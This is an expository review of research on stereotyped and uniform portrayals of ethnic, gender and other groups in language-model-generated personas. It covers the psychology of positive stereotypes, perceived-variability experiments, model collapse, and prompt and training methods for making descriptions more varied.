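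The articles may also have worked not through flattery but because a report that Black children already score higher in athletics strongly implies that the difference is inborn. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that their articles may have suggested this, and that they tested only one positive stereotype. The intelligence article was written in the same scientific style and did not have the same effect, but that could be because readers rejected its claim and so had no difference to explain.

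GPT-4 used the same stereotype when it described a Black man as 6 feet 2 inches tall with "a strong, athletic build". Few readers would object to that sentence. The experiments can't show whether reading it would change anyone's beliefs about inborn differences, because it describes one imaginary man and cites no research.

### Warm but not competent

Praising a group for one quality can imply that it lacks another. In 2002, Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy, Peter Glick and Jun Xu proposed the stereotype content model, which sorts stereotypes by warmth and competence. People tend to see a group as having one but lacking the other. Americans, for instance, often see older people as warm but not very competent, and Asian and rich people as competent but cold.

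Glick and Fiske had already described a version of this for women. "Benevolent sexism" is the belief that women are purer, kinder and more refined than men, and so need men's protection. It sounds nicer than open hostility, but it can justify keeping women out of demanding jobs for their own good. In a 2007 study by Benoit Dardenne and colleagues, women who heard that women are more cultured than men did worse on a test of working memory than women who heard openly hostile remarks. (This is another experiment in which a brief remark changes test performance, so it needs the same caution as the math studies.)

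Readers can also infer a negative trait that a flattering description leaves out. When Nicolas Kervyn, Hilary Bergsieker and Fiske described a woman at work only as warm and friendly, people judged her less competent than a man with the same description. The people being praised seem to expect this inference. Siy and Cheryan later found that Asian Americans and women who heard a positive stereotype about their group suspected the speaker of believing the negative ones too.

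Positive stereotypes can affect the advice people give. In 2010, Czopp had White participants play the role of a career counselor for a student who was struggling in class but excelled at sports. The student's file was identical except for the photograph, which showed either a Black or a White boy. Men who believed strongly in positive stereotypes of Black people told the Black student to concentrate on sports and the White student on schoolwork. Their general dislike of Black people didn't predict this advice, so they probably meant well. It was still bad advice, since fewer than one in a thousand high school football players turn professional. Women in the study didn't show this pattern, which is a reason to replicate the study.

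GPT-4 called an Asian woman's petite frame "both elegant and unassuming". The description is flattering, but few people would choose a leader for being unassuming. It doesn't fit the model's usual picture of Asian people as competent but cold, and is closer to the stereotype of women in general. This suggests studying the stereotypes of a combined group, such as Asian women, directly rather than adding together the stereotypes of Asian people and of women.

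Research across many samples has established that people see some groups as warm but incompetent. There is less evidence that a single flattering description lowers a reader's opinion of someone's abilities.

### Strength as a duty

GPT-4 described one Black woman's eyes as sparkling with "an unspoken strength and resilience". Researchers call the ideal behind such phrases the Strong Black Woman schema, or set of expectations. HealthyWomen's *The Strong Black Woman Schema* lists its five parts, which the nursing researcher Cheryl Woods-Giscombé identified by interviewing Black women. Under the schema, a Black woman should show strength, help others, suppress her emotions, resist being vulnerable or dependent, and be determined to succeed with limited resources. The word "unspoken" in GPT-4's description fits the expectation that she suppress her emotions.

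Cheng and colleagues point to studies that link the ideal to psychological distress, poor health and suicidal behavior. They also argue that praising people for withstanding hardship makes the hardship seem normal. Fixing the hardship then seems less urgent, because Black women are expected to cope with it.

The health research is mixed. Thomas and colleagues reviewed 25 years of it and call the ideal a paradox, because it can damage Black women's health while also encouraging resilience. *The Strong Black Woman Schema and Mental Health* (2025) studied 135 Black women and found that "personal mastery", a sense of control over one's life, helped explain why those who endorsed the ideal had worse mental health. In interviews for other studies, Black women have said that the pressure to be strong hid their depression and kept them from seeking treatment. But HealthyWomen describes a study in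 which the ideal seemed to protect women from some of the health effects of chronic racial discrimination.

Most of this evidence is about women who hold the ideal themselves, and it's hard to tell cause from effect. A hard life could harm a woman's health and also give her more need to see herself as strong. The evidence also doesn't show that reading about a resilient character is harmful.

Experiments more directly support the idea that praise can make inequality seem acceptable. In 2003, Kay and John Jost had people read about someone who was "poor but happy" or "poor but honest", and these readers then judged society to be fairer. In 2011, Julia Becker and Stephen Wright found that women who read benevolently sexist statements became less willing to take action for women's rights, while hostile statements made them more willing. Neither experiment was about race or resilience, but "oppressed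 but strong" resembles "poor but happy" in pairing a hardship with a good quality.

### Tropicalism, Orientalism and exoticism

As Cheng and colleagues point out, GPT-4's compliments also repeat clichés that scholars have long criticized in Western media:

- *Tropicalism*, the cliché of bright colors and rhythmic music, also sexualizes Latin American people. GPT-4's "curvaceous" Latina women are an example.
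- *Orientalism* became a famous term in 1978 through the literary scholar Edward Said, who argued that romantic images of the East helped to justify colonial rule. When GPT-4 compares a Middle Eastern person's eyeliner to that of ancient Egyptian royalty, it connects someone alive today with a civilization that ended about two thousand years ago.
- *Exoticism* presents people as attractive because they seem foreign. One of GPT-4's Asian women has golden skin that is "seemingly untouched by time".

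All three are written from an outsider's point of view. A woman in Seoul has little reason to notice that her eyes are almond-shaped, since most of the eyes she sees every day are too. Cheng and colleagues similarly say that words such as "petite" and "curvy" only make sense by comparison with a White norm. That goes a little too far, because "tall" is also a comparison, and GPT-4 used it for men in general.

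These terms help identify a pattern, but they don't measure harm. A scholar can show that a phrase resembles an old cliché without showing that today's readers take it that way. Some Latina readers might find "vibrant" insulting, while others might use it in their own profiles.

### Why mention it at all?

A letter of recommendation for an accountant who belongs to a fictional group, the Islanders, might say, "She is punctual, good with figures, and always sober." Calling her "always sober" is a compliment, but it makes the reader wonder whether other Islanders are sober.

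The philosopher Paul Grice explained this kind of inference in 1975. People in a conversation normally expect each other to say relevant things, so when a remark seems to have no point, listeners look for an assumption that would give it one. For example, mentioning that an accountant is sober suggests there was some reason to expect otherwise.

Cheng and colleagues apply this to the word "independent", which was distinctive only of women in GPT-3.5's personas. The argument has three steps:

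1. Readers assume that a description mentions a trait because it is worth mentioning.
2. The model mentions independence for women and leaves it out for men, although plenty of men are independent too.
3. Readers can make sense of this by assuming that independence is normal in a man and surprising in a woman.

The model may therefore repeat the old stereotype while seeming to contradict it. The same reasoning applies to "leader" and "powerful", which GPT-3.5 used only for Black people, and to "embrace" and "authentic", which were distinctive only in the models' descriptions of nonbinary people.

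This argument holds even if a language model doesn't intend to imply anything, because people interpret text as if someone meant it. They would draw the same conclusion from the letter if a program had written it.

A more serious objection is that most users see one persona, not hundreds. Someone who reads only about an independent woman can't know that the model leaves the word out for men. The inference then depends on what the reader already expects, and a reader who has never thought of women as dependent may not notice anything. If a user asks the model to describe a woman, details about women's independence may also seem relevant because the user brought up gender.

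No experiment has tested the argument on readers of these personas, but there is some evidence for a blunter version. In a 2006 study by Garcia and colleagues, women who heard "you did really well for a woman" were angrier than those who heard the praise without the last three words. GPT-3.5 never wrote "for a woman", so the argument's force depends on how many readers would add it themselves. The argument implies that adding compliments for one group can't fix a stereotype unless the model uses the same words for everybody else.

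### Are positive stereotypes ever harmless?

Many people like the positive stereotypes of their own group. When Daphna Oyserman and Izumi Sakamoto asked Asian Americans in 1997 about the label "model minority", 52% reacted negatively, but 26% reacted positively and 16% were ambivalent. One respondent mentioned taking "great pride in it". Women who endorse benevolent sexism also tend to say they are more satisfied with their lives, although this correlation doesn't show that the belief makes them happier.

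Siy and Cheryan accept that identifying closely with a group can be a good experience. They object when other people impose that identity on someone instead of letting the person choose it. GPT-4's first-person personas blur this distinction because a sentence about pride in one's ancestors sounds like a woman describing herself, even though GPT-4 wrote it.

Positive stereotypes may also bring advantages. In PsyPost's *For Asian American students, racial stereotypes help boost achievement*, a sociologist describes a book she wrote with Min Zhou, based on a survey of 4,780 adult children of immigrants and 140 interviews. They argue that teachers expect more of Asian American students, who then do better. The effect of teachers' expectations is hard to separate from everything else in these students' lives, but the idea is at least as plausible as choking under pressure. The failed replications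 weaken the evidence for choking, but they also undermine the claim that a subtle reminder of a flattering stereotype raises test scores.

Some generalizations are true on average, which makes them harder to criticize. Asian American students score higher on average than other groups on most standardized tests in the United States, and most professional basketball players there are Black. A model that never mentioned such facts would be less accurate.

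But you can infer little about one person from a group's average. Suppose Islanders swim better than Mainlanders by half a standard deviation on average. If ability in both groups follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen Islander will outswim a randomly chosen Mainlander only 64% of the time. A model that described every Islander as a strong swimmer would be wrong about many of them, even though the difference between the groups is real.

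## Do uniform portrayals change what readers believe?

The experiments on compliments tested particular stereotypes, but readers may also react to how alike a group's members seem. Much of the evidence on this comes from Markus Brauer and Abdelatif Er-rafiy, two social psychologists then working in France. In their experiments, people who came to see a minority group as more varied became less prejudiced against it. These results don't show that uniform portrayals make people more prejudiced, and the clearest test of that idea found no such effect.

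### Mint tea and spelling mistakes

In *Increasing perceived variability reduces prejudice and discrimination*, Brauer and Er-rafiy (2011) asked 63 French psychology students to find the spelling mistakes in an excerpt from a travel journal about Morocco. In one version, the writer described "the Moroccans" as a single group who talk loudly and drink mint tea. The other version mentioned farmers, working women, elderly people and other subgroups. A separate group of readers had rated the two texts as equally positive.

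Two weeks later, the students who had read about subgroups saw Moroccans as more varied. They also scored lower on a prejudice scale from 1 to 28, averaging 9.2 compared with 13.0. This experiment is the most like reading a model's output, since the students only read a short text. But Brauer and Er-rafiy gave each version to whole classes, and there were only four classes, so something unusual about one class could explain part of the gap.

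Their second experiment does more to separate uniformity from content. It involved 108 women in groups of three, who believed that three Chinese students were working in the next room. They saw these students' supposed answers to questions about work. For some groups the answers were close together, such as 1, 2 and 3, and for others they were far apart, such as −4, 3 and 7. The average was the same either way. The women then divided €100 and some imaginary supplies between the two groups, and those who had seen the varied answers favored their own group less. (Brauer and Er-rafiy left out one unusual group of three. Including it weakened the effect.)

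### A poster in eight schools

Er-rafiy and Brauer (2013), in *Modifying perceived variability*, tested a poster designed for public campaigns. It showed 12 Arab men and women, most with a short label such as "Yamina, 59 years, optimistic" or "Aïcha, 30 years, stingy". The slogan was "What makes us the same—is that we are all different."

In the largest test, the poster hung in classrooms at four French high schools for two weeks, while four similar schools had no poster. About two weeks after it came down, 64% of students in the poster schools agreed to sign a petition against discrimination, compared with 31% in the other schools.

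The table gives the main prejudice or discrimination result from seven of the eight experiments in the two papers. The last column is the difference in standard deviations, calculated from the published averages.

| Experiment | People | More variety | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel journal, 2011 | 63 | Prejudice 9.2 | 13.0 (uniform text) | 0.9 |
| Chinese students, 2011 | 108 | Favoritism −0.26 | 0.25 (similar answers) | 0.9 |
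| Poster, then an Arab woman drops her bag, 2011 | 43 | 91% help | 59% (poster about fruit) | – |
| Poster in a waiting room, 2013 | 43 | Prejudice 8.3 | 12.2 (poster about fruit) | 1.0 |
| Poster on a library door, 2013 | 50 | Prejudice 7.2 | 11.0 (no poster) | 1.1 |
| Poster in schools, 2013 | 1,012 | Prejudice 9.4 | 15.7 (no poster) | 0.9 |
| Poster in university classes, 2013 | 486 | Prejudice 13.3 | 18.2 to 19.1 (three other posters) | – |

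These effects are remarkably large for a poster. The school study had 1,012 students, but its result is less certain than usual for a sample that size, because Er-rafiy and Brauer randomly assigned only eight schools but analyzed the 48 classes as if they had assigned each one separately. The results also didn't depend on whether students remembered seeing the poster, which is odd for such a strong effect. The library test wasn't randomized, since the two conditions ran on different days.

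One poster in the university experiment showed the same 12 faces without names or traits, along with the words "Discrimination . . . STOP!!!" This poster did not reduce prejudice, so a varied set of faces may achieve little if viewers learn nothing about the people.

The poster also reduced negative stereotypes of Arabs, but positive stereotypes didn't change in either experiment that measured them. Answers to the questions about positive traits were less consistent, so the experiments may have missed a small effect. Still, GPT-4's stereotypes were mostly positive, so these experiments give little reason to expect that more varied descriptions would stop readers from believing them.

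### Does sameness make people more prejudiced?

The experiments with the travel journal and the Chinese students compared varied portrayals with uniform ones. No participants saw neutral material, so the results can't show whether varied portrayals reduced prejudice or uniform ones increased it.

In the remaining experiment in the 2011 paper, Brauer and Er-rafiy had some students memorize photographs of eight Arab people by writing sentences of the form "Whereas some individuals …, other individuals …". Others wrote sentences beginning "They are all …", and a third group, the neutral condition, skipped the task. All 129 students then read four CVs and chose two candidates to interview. The best CV had either a French or an Arab name.

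| Task before the CVs | Perceived variety of Arabs, from 1 to 28 | Interviewed the best candidate, Arab name | Interviewed the best candidate, French name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write about differences | 19.6 | 96% | 96% |
| Write about similarities | 13.6 | 64% | 96% |
| No task | 13.5 | 67% | 95% |

Thinking about differences eliminated the discrimination, while thinking about similarities had almost no effect. Brauer and Er-rafiy suggest that similarities had little effect because the students already saw Arabs as uniform.

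Writing about differences raised perceived variety by 6 points, while writing about similarities probably lowered it by no more than about 2.5, given the spread of the answers. The interview result is much less certain. Only about 20 students in each condition saw the Arab name, so the difference between 64% and 67% has a margin of error of almost 30 points.

If Brauer and Er-rafiy are right, uniform portrayals would have little effect on readers who already think a group's members are all alike. They could matter more for a group that readers know nothing about, such as a small nationality, but nobody in these experiments judged such a group. Uniform text might also do harm by replacing varied text that would have reduced prejudice.

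### When the uniform portrayal is flattering

Thinking about the variety within a group seems to weaken good feelings toward it as well as bad ones. *Increasing Perceived Variability Reduces Prejudice and Discrimination* (Er-rafiy and Brauer, 2012) describes experiments with students who liked firefighters and disliked police officers. Students who thought about differences within each group liked firefighters less, disliked the police less, and were less certain of their feelings.

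By the same logic, a uniform and flattering set of personas could make readers like a group more. Someone who read the ten Islander stories, in which a fisherman's daughter always becomes a doctor and opens a clinic, might admire Islanders and still treat them as interchangeable. A prejudice scale would count this as an improvement, so it would be the wrong test for GPT-4's personas.

Some evidence suggests that all-positive portrayals of a group are less persuasive than mixed ones. *Social Science*, an article in the university alumni magazine *On Wisconsin*, describes a later study by Brauer in which a poster showing African Americans with both positive and negative traits reduced prejudice more than one showing only positive traits. According to *Seeing Diversity Lessens Discrimination*, a summary from the research center Stanford SPARQ, all-positive portrayals make people suspicious and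 reinforce the impression that the group is homogeneous. Brauer, Er-rafiy and colleagues (2012) add that earlier attempts to link a group with positive ideas had changed people's automatic associations, but not their answers on prejudice scales.

This evidence may not apply to personas. People know that a campaign poster is meant to change their minds, but someone who asks a chatbot for a character has less reason to be suspicious.

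### Does variety weaken a stereotype?

Prejudice is a feeling about a group, and a person can believe a stereotype without disliking anyone. *Perceived variability and stereotype change* (Hewstone and Hamberger, 2000) is the usual reference for how perceived variability affects stereotypes. Er-rafiy and Brauer cite it for the finding that people associate a trait less strongly with a group when they think its members differ on that trait.

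Brauer and Er-rafiy consider this link nearly true by definition. They compare a stereotype to a statistical test of whether two groups differ. The more the members of either group vary, the less a given difference between the averages stands out:

strength of the stereotype ≈ difference between the averages / spread within the groups

If people think that Islanders swim 10 points better than Mainlanders on average, and they perceive a spread of 5 points, the ratio of the difference to the spread is 2. If they perceive a spread of 20 points, the ratio is 0.5, although the averages are the same. But if a stereotype just means a belief about the average, a stronger stereotype doesn't necessarily go with a smaller perceived spread. In Park and Judd's comparison of measures, the strength of people's stereotypes was unrelated to the spread they perceived.

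In two studies reported in *Cognitive models of stereotype change*, Hewstone, Johnston and Aird (1992) gave people information that contradicted a stereotype, either concentrated in two extreme members of a group or spread across six. When the group was uniform, the concentrated information weakened the stereotype more. When the group was varied, the pattern made no difference, and people recalled or estimated more information that fit the stereotype. Perhaps an exception stands out more in a uniform group. If so, someone who has read uniform portrayals of a group might learn more from an exception than someone who has read varied ones.

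Lambert and Wyer (1990), in *Stereotypes and social judgment*, found that people who thought a group was varied still based their liking for a member partly on their liking for the group. Brauer and Er-rafiy's theory predicts that group membership matters less in that case.

### A failed attempt with videos

The most serious challenge comes from Hsieh, Faulkner and Wickes, in *Perceived Variability as a Video-Media Prejudice Reduction Intervention*. They made new videos to increase perceived variability and tested them in two preregistered experiments, one in the field and one online. The videos did not reduce prejudice. People who perceived more variety tended to be less prejudiced, but the correlation was weak, and weaker in the larger online experiment.

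One failed set of videos doesn't refute the theory, since the videos may have been poor. But the weak correlation is a problem for the theory regardless of their quality.

Paluck, Porat and colleagues (2021) reviewed 418 experiments on reducing prejudice and found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results are more likely to be published. In 76% of the studies, the intervention was brief or otherwise light, and its long-term effect was unclear. The large effects in Brauer and Er-rafiy's early results could well be overestimates.

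### Has anyone tested AI-written portrayals?

No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of uniformity in AI-written portrayals on readers' beliefs. The readers in *TALES* and the raters in *StereoTales* judged what models had written, but neither study measured whether reading it changed their beliefs about a group.

The closest evidence comes from a study in which Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot showed people an image generator's pictures of financial managers, most of whom were White men. Afterward, people were somewhat more likely to pick a White man from a set of faces as the probable financial manager. This supports the idea that generated content can shift beliefs about who holds a job, but the viewers didn't judge how much White men differ from one another.

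A direct test would give each reader ten personas from the same group. One set of readers would get ten similar lives and another would get ten different ones, with the same average rating for favorability and for each stereotyped trait. A third set would read ten texts about something else, to show whether any difference comes from harm done by the similar personas or benefit from the varied ones. The researchers would then ask all the readers how much the group's members differ, whether they share an inborn nature, and which of several people to hire, ideally repeating the questions a month later. Some readers should see only one persona, to test the effect on ordinary users, who may never ask for more.

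### One writer with millions of readers

A reader who sees only one persona can't tell that the model's other personas are similar. If a million people each ask for one Islander and all get the doctor with the clinic, they may all end up with the same picture of Islanders. The experiments on perceived variability don't cover this case, because their participants learned about several members of a group or about the group as a whole.

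For people who do read many portrayals, it matters whether the texts come from different writers. Suppose every writer has a personal slant on Islanders, and each text also varies by chance. After a reader averages k texts, the remaining error depends on where they came from:

- k different writers: (variance between writers + variance within a writer) / k
- one writer: variance between writers + (variance within a writer) / k

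If the variance between writers is 4 and the variance within a writer is 1, the average of 20 texts by 20 people has an error variance of 5/20 = 0.25, while the average of 20 texts by one writer has an error variance of 4 + 1/20 = 4.05. Reading more texts by the same writer averages out the chance variation between them but doesn't reduce the writer's slant.

A language model is like the single writer, and switching to another model may not help much, since models from different companies produced many of the same stereotypes in *StereoTales*.

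A model learns from a huge number of people, though, so its slant could be smaller than a typical person's. A reader might get a fairer picture of Islanders from a bland model than from one hostile neighbor. Human authors also copy one another, as the Hallmark films show. The size of any effect depends on how often people read generated portrayals of a group compared with how often they meet its members or see them on television. None of these studies measured these frequencies.

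### When models learn from models

Uniform portrayals could also affect later models. People publish generated text online, and developers collect web pages as training data. Some developers also deliberately train models on another model's answers. If the generated text is less varied than human writing, the new model learns from a narrower range, and its own preference training may narrow that range further.

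The Islanders' occupations show how this could work. In the earlier example, preference training turned 50% doctors, 25% lawyers and 25% teachers into 80%, 10% and 10% by cubing and rescaling the shares. Now suppose that a fraction s of the next model's training text comes from the previous model:

share in the new text = (1 − s) × share in human text + s × share in the previous model's text

Each new model then goes through the same preference training.

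| Generated share of the training text (s) | Doctors, first model | Doctors, second model | Doctors, after many models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 80% | 85% | 86% |
| 50% | 80% | 96% | 99% |
| All | 80% | Over 99% | Nearly 100% |

A little generated text does limited damage here because the human text keeps reintroducing lawyers and teachers. When half the text is generated, they almost disappear. The cubing is arbitrary, and if preference training had a weaker effect, all of these numbers would be less extreme.

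Researchers have demonstrated parts of this process. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose rare content first, which they call model collapse. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that developers can prevent collapse by adding the generated data to the original human data instead of replacing it. Small amounts of text can also matter, as the cliché about Elias and the lighthouse showed.

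This process may make commercial models' portrayals of ethnic or national groups more uniform, but that is still a conjecture. Developers filter their training text and rarely reveal how much of it is generated. Even if variety declines, it could decline equally for every group, leaving the gap between groups unchanged. Researchers could run the same prompts on successive versions of a model to see whether the gap is growing, but changes in preference training could also widen it. To identify the cause, they would have to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of generated text.

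## What makes the descriptions more varied?

The wording of the prompt is the easiest thing to change. Prompts tend to work better when they give the model something to write about besides the group. There is good evidence that this makes portrayals less stereotyped, but less evidence that it makes them more varied.

### Giving the model a topic

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) tested how much GPT-4's answers caricature the named group. They used 15 personas: five ethnic groups, three genders, three political leanings, three ages and a plain "person".

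In one setting, GPT-4 wrote comments that a persona had supposedly posted to an online forum. The topics came in 30 pairs, each with a general and a specific version, such as "abortion" and "should abortion be legal?" In the other, GPT-4 answered interview questions as the persona, using 30 contentious questions from Pew Research Center surveys. The researchers collected 100 answers for every combination of persona and topic.

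The first of two tests was whether a program could tell a persona's answers from those of a plain "person" on the same topic. If it couldn't, the answers can't be caricatures. The program did better than chance for every persona, and in the interviews its accuracy was always above 95%. It was least accurate on forum comments by "a man" and "a woman". But distinctive answers aren't necessarily caricatures, because groups sometimes hold different opinions.

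The second test was whether the answers leaned toward the group or toward the topic. For the imaginary Islanders and the topic of income tax, it would work like this:

1. Collect comments by Islanders with no topic, and comments about income tax by a plain "person".
2. Find the words that distinguish the two sets, perhaps "boat" and "deduction", with the same statistics as in the Marked Words method.
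3. Use the embeddings of those words to define a direction that runs from the topic to the group.
4. Compute how closely each set of comments points in that direction, by average cosine similarity, and rescale the result:

exaggeration = (group on topic − person on topic) / (group without topic − person on topic)

If the averages are 0.1 for Islanders on income tax, −0.2 for a person on income tax and 0.3 for Islanders with no topic, the score is (0.1 + 0.2) / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. A score of 0 would mean that the Islanders' comments on tax lean no further toward boats than anyone else's, and a score of 1 would mean that they lean as far as the Islanders' comments with no topic.

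In the forum, nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest average scores. In the interviews, nonbinary, Hispanic, 80-year-old, conservative and Middle Eastern personas did. In one comment about reading guitar music, written as a nonbinary person, GPT-4 wrote little about reading music and described the guitar as a way to express oneself that "transcends the limits of gender".

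General topics produced more caricature than specific ones. The five topics with the most caricature were health, philosophy and religion, education and communications, relationships, and finance and business. The researchers also tested five levels of detail, from "health" to a question about the best thing someone ever did for their mental health during a very dark period, and caricature scores fell as the topic became more specific.

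GPT-4's personas are ornate partly because a prompt like "Describe an Asian woman" gives the model little to write about except the group.

### What a low caricature score can miss

The "Asian" and "woman" personas had surprisingly low scores. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang suggest that this may reflect the model's implicit defaults, but they note that a low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. For example, when given no topic, GPT-4 wrote as a woman who was extremely satisfied with her new vacuum cleaner. The test compares a group's answers on a topic with the same group's comments when no topic is given, so it could easily miss a stereotype that appears only with certain topics.

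A low score also doesn't mean the answers are varied. The researchers print six comments by "a man" as examples of answers without caricature. The comments are on topic, but they are nearly the same review. All six begin with "I recently", and five recommend a phone, a laptop, a car or a guitar guide.

Specific topics may therefore reduce caricature without reducing homogeneity bias. The chef stories that Lee and colleagues collected fit this pattern.

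### Names and interviews

The way a prompt states someone's identity also matters. Lutz and colleagues tested nine types of prompt, combining three ways of signaling the group with three ways of assigning the role. They signaled the group with a label, a surname, or an entry in a form ("a person of gender 'female'"). They assigned the role through a direct instruction, an interview, or the third person ("Think of").

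Surnames and interviews produced the fewest distinctive words in all five models. Fewer self-descriptions by Black characters included words such as "resilience" and "strength", and fewer descriptions of people from minority groups mentioned "heritage" or "culture". The two methods also tended to make the descriptions more varied, except in Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, the models with the least variety overall. The smallest model, OLMo-2-7B, did best.

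In one model, English prompts that began "Think of" and used the label "Hispanic" produced self-descriptions that were almost all in another language. Using surnames instead of labels nearly eliminated this problem.

The results for surnames probably overstate the benefit. Lutz and colleagues collected ten answers for each of ten surnames per group, but used the same label for all 100 answers in the comparison. Ten different prompts will usually produce more variety than one, even if the surnames don't convey the group. Given surnames common among Black Americans, some models placed characters in France, including a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" from Paris. Such descriptions may contain fewer stereotypes about Black Americans only because the characters aren't Black Americans.

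Interviews are the more convincing remedy because they avoid both problems, stating the group openly and not relying on a list of names. It is less clear that they narrow the gap between groups. Interviews and surnames reduced group differences in the number of distinctive words in every model, but they reduced differences on all the measures of written text only in the two OLMo models.

Names also carry other associations. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that Americans tend to associate typically Black names with lower income and a criminal record. It recommends using many different names and adding much more information about each person.

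### From a group to a person

More information helps only if it is about the person. An invented prompt shows the difference:

1. "Describe an Islander."
2. "Describe a poor, 58-year-old Islander woman from a fishing village."
3. "Describe Ines, an Islander who repairs elevators and hates being late."
4. "Ines, an Islander, repairs elevators. She is stuck in a shaft an hour before her brother's wedding. She thinks he is marrying too soon, and she still owes him money. Write their phone call."

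The first prompt is about Islanders in general. The second is longer, but it mostly adds other groups that have their own stereotypes (poor people, older people, women and villagers). The third adds a job and a habit for the model to write about. The fourth is about a phone call between two people who disagree, and being an Islander is one detail among many.

The second prompt resembles one in *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), in which a researcher asked a model to imagine a low-income, 18-year-old Latina from Texas who would be the first in her family to attend college. The researcher felt that the answers portrayed the student's community in terms of what it lacked. When she left out the labels, the student's main problem was keeping up with deadlines. This is one person's impression of a few answers, but it fits the finding by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues that a fuller demographic profile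 did not remove coded words.

There is better evidence for adding a great deal of personal detail. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A model then answered survey questions as each person. The current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, gives these results:

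| What the model knew about the person | Answers that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A short paragraph the person had written | 59.7% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| (The person's own answers two weeks later) | 79.5% |

Always guessing the most common answer would score 59.3%, so the demographic facts were almost useless for predicting what an individual would say. The interviews and surveys together also closed 57% of the gap in spread between the simulated and real answers. A short paragraph did not improve accuracy, which suggests the few details about Ines would not be enough to simulate a real woman. They may be enough for fiction, though, because a novelist doesn't need to match anyone's survey answers.

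Another approach is to write a person's life story first and find out their demographic group afterward. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024), a model writes life stories from an open-ended prompt, so it doesn't begin with a group label that could shape the whole story. The researchers then ask demographic questions about each character and choose a set that matches the population they want to study. *Anamnesis* (2026) turns this method into a public tool.

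Ten answers to the detailed fourth prompt would probably be more alike than ten answers to the first, because all ten would be about Ines in the elevator shaft. The user has to supply the variety by changing the details each time, and more detail won't help if every prompt is about a fisherman's daughter.

### Asking for several people at once

If one request asks for several answers, a model can add some variety itself because it can take the earlier answers into account as it writes each new one. It can't do this when each answer comes from a separate request.

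Zhang and colleagues developed a version of this called verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for several answers, for example five, and the probability of each. When they asked one model for stories beginning "Without a goodbye" in separate prompts, three were about a woman named Elara who had vanished from her bed. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about a friend's email, the last star in the universe and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

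In tests with poems, stories and jokes, texts from verbalized sampling were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as texts from separate requests. Human raters saw smaller gains. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they gave pairs of stories an average of 2.74 with separate requests, 2.76 with an ordinary list and 3.06 with verbalized sampling.

Asking the model for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once. On simple questions with up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request scored 93% for coverage, compared with 78% for the original verbalized sampling prompt. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) found that answers written in a list, or one after another with the earlier ones in view, were more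 diverse than independent answers and of similar quality.

None of these experiments compared ethnic or national groups. A list of five Islanders could easily contain five different clichés. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, report that asking for "diverse personas" typically produces people who cluster around stereotypes. To avoid this, they have the model first place each person on chosen scales, such as how cautious or how religious they are, and then write the full descriptions.

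A second program improved this procedure by rewriting its code over 500 rounds. On new scenarios, the resulting versions scored higher than all the alternatives on six measures of diversity. These measures are based on the personas' answers to questionnaires, so they don't show whether the text of the descriptions was more varied. The basic idea is still easy to use by hand. Someone who needs descriptions of ten Islanders can decide in advance that one is shy and devout, another is loud and in debt, and so on.

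Lists also do little for people who need only one character, because those who use the first Islander on the list may still all get the same one.

### Asking the model to criticize its draft

In *Improving Diversity of Demographic Representation in Large Language Models*, Lahoti, Blumm and colleagues (2023) tested a longer procedure on Flan-PaLM, a Google model from 2022. They asked it to name people in 105 professions. The model then wrote several critiques of how its answer lacked diversity, used them to write several new drafts, and voted for the best one.

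The average entropy of the people's ethnicity rose from 0.04 to 0.76 bits. Telling the model to give a diverse answer raised it only to 0.10, and the researchers concluded that this instruction didn't help.

That conclusion is too harsh, because the averages count any answer that names nobody as zero, and the model originally named people only 26% of the time. Dividing each average by the share of answers that named someone gives about 0.15 bits for the original answers, 0.42 for the plain instruction and 0.82 for the full procedure. The instruction therefore helped when the model named anyone, though the full procedure helped much more.

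This study measured which groups appear in an answer, not how much the members of one group differ. Critiques may be less useful for increasing variety within a group. A model rereading one story about an Islander doctor can't detect that the previous nine were also about doctors unless the prompt includes all ten.

Other instructions have had mixed effects. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), telling a model to act as an unbiased analyst reduced bias against speakers of African American English in Claude Haiku but increased it in Llama 3.2. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) tested image generators with prompts such as "cup for women". Changing the prompts reliably reduced the differences between groups, but only one model improved on both those differences and the lack of variety within groups.

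### Changing the training

Prompts rely on users, most of whom will never think about homogeneity bias. A change to the training would help everyone, but it would have to cover more than preference optimization. When Zhang and colleagues tested an open model on poems, its diversity score fell from 45% to 21% after supervised fine-tuning, and to 11% after preference optimization. With verbalized sampling, the final model still scored about 30%, so training seems to make some of the variety harder to reach without destroying it.

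Park and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and survey answers. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. When they trained it on demographic facts alone, it reached only 62.2%, so training didn't make up for the missing detail. The model learned to answer specific survey questions, so it is unclear how much this training would improve written descriptions.

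Rios-Sialer mentions two early proposals: choosing training data for its diversity, and training models to reflect many people's values instead of one average. Neither has clearly narrowed the gap between ethnic groups. Waiting for larger models is unlikely to be enough. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a large Llama model exaggerated the influence of people's identity on their opinions at least as much as a small Llama model did.

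### Declining to write a group portrait

A model could also refuse to describe a typical member of a group. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang say researchers might agree not to simulate certain personas or topics at all.

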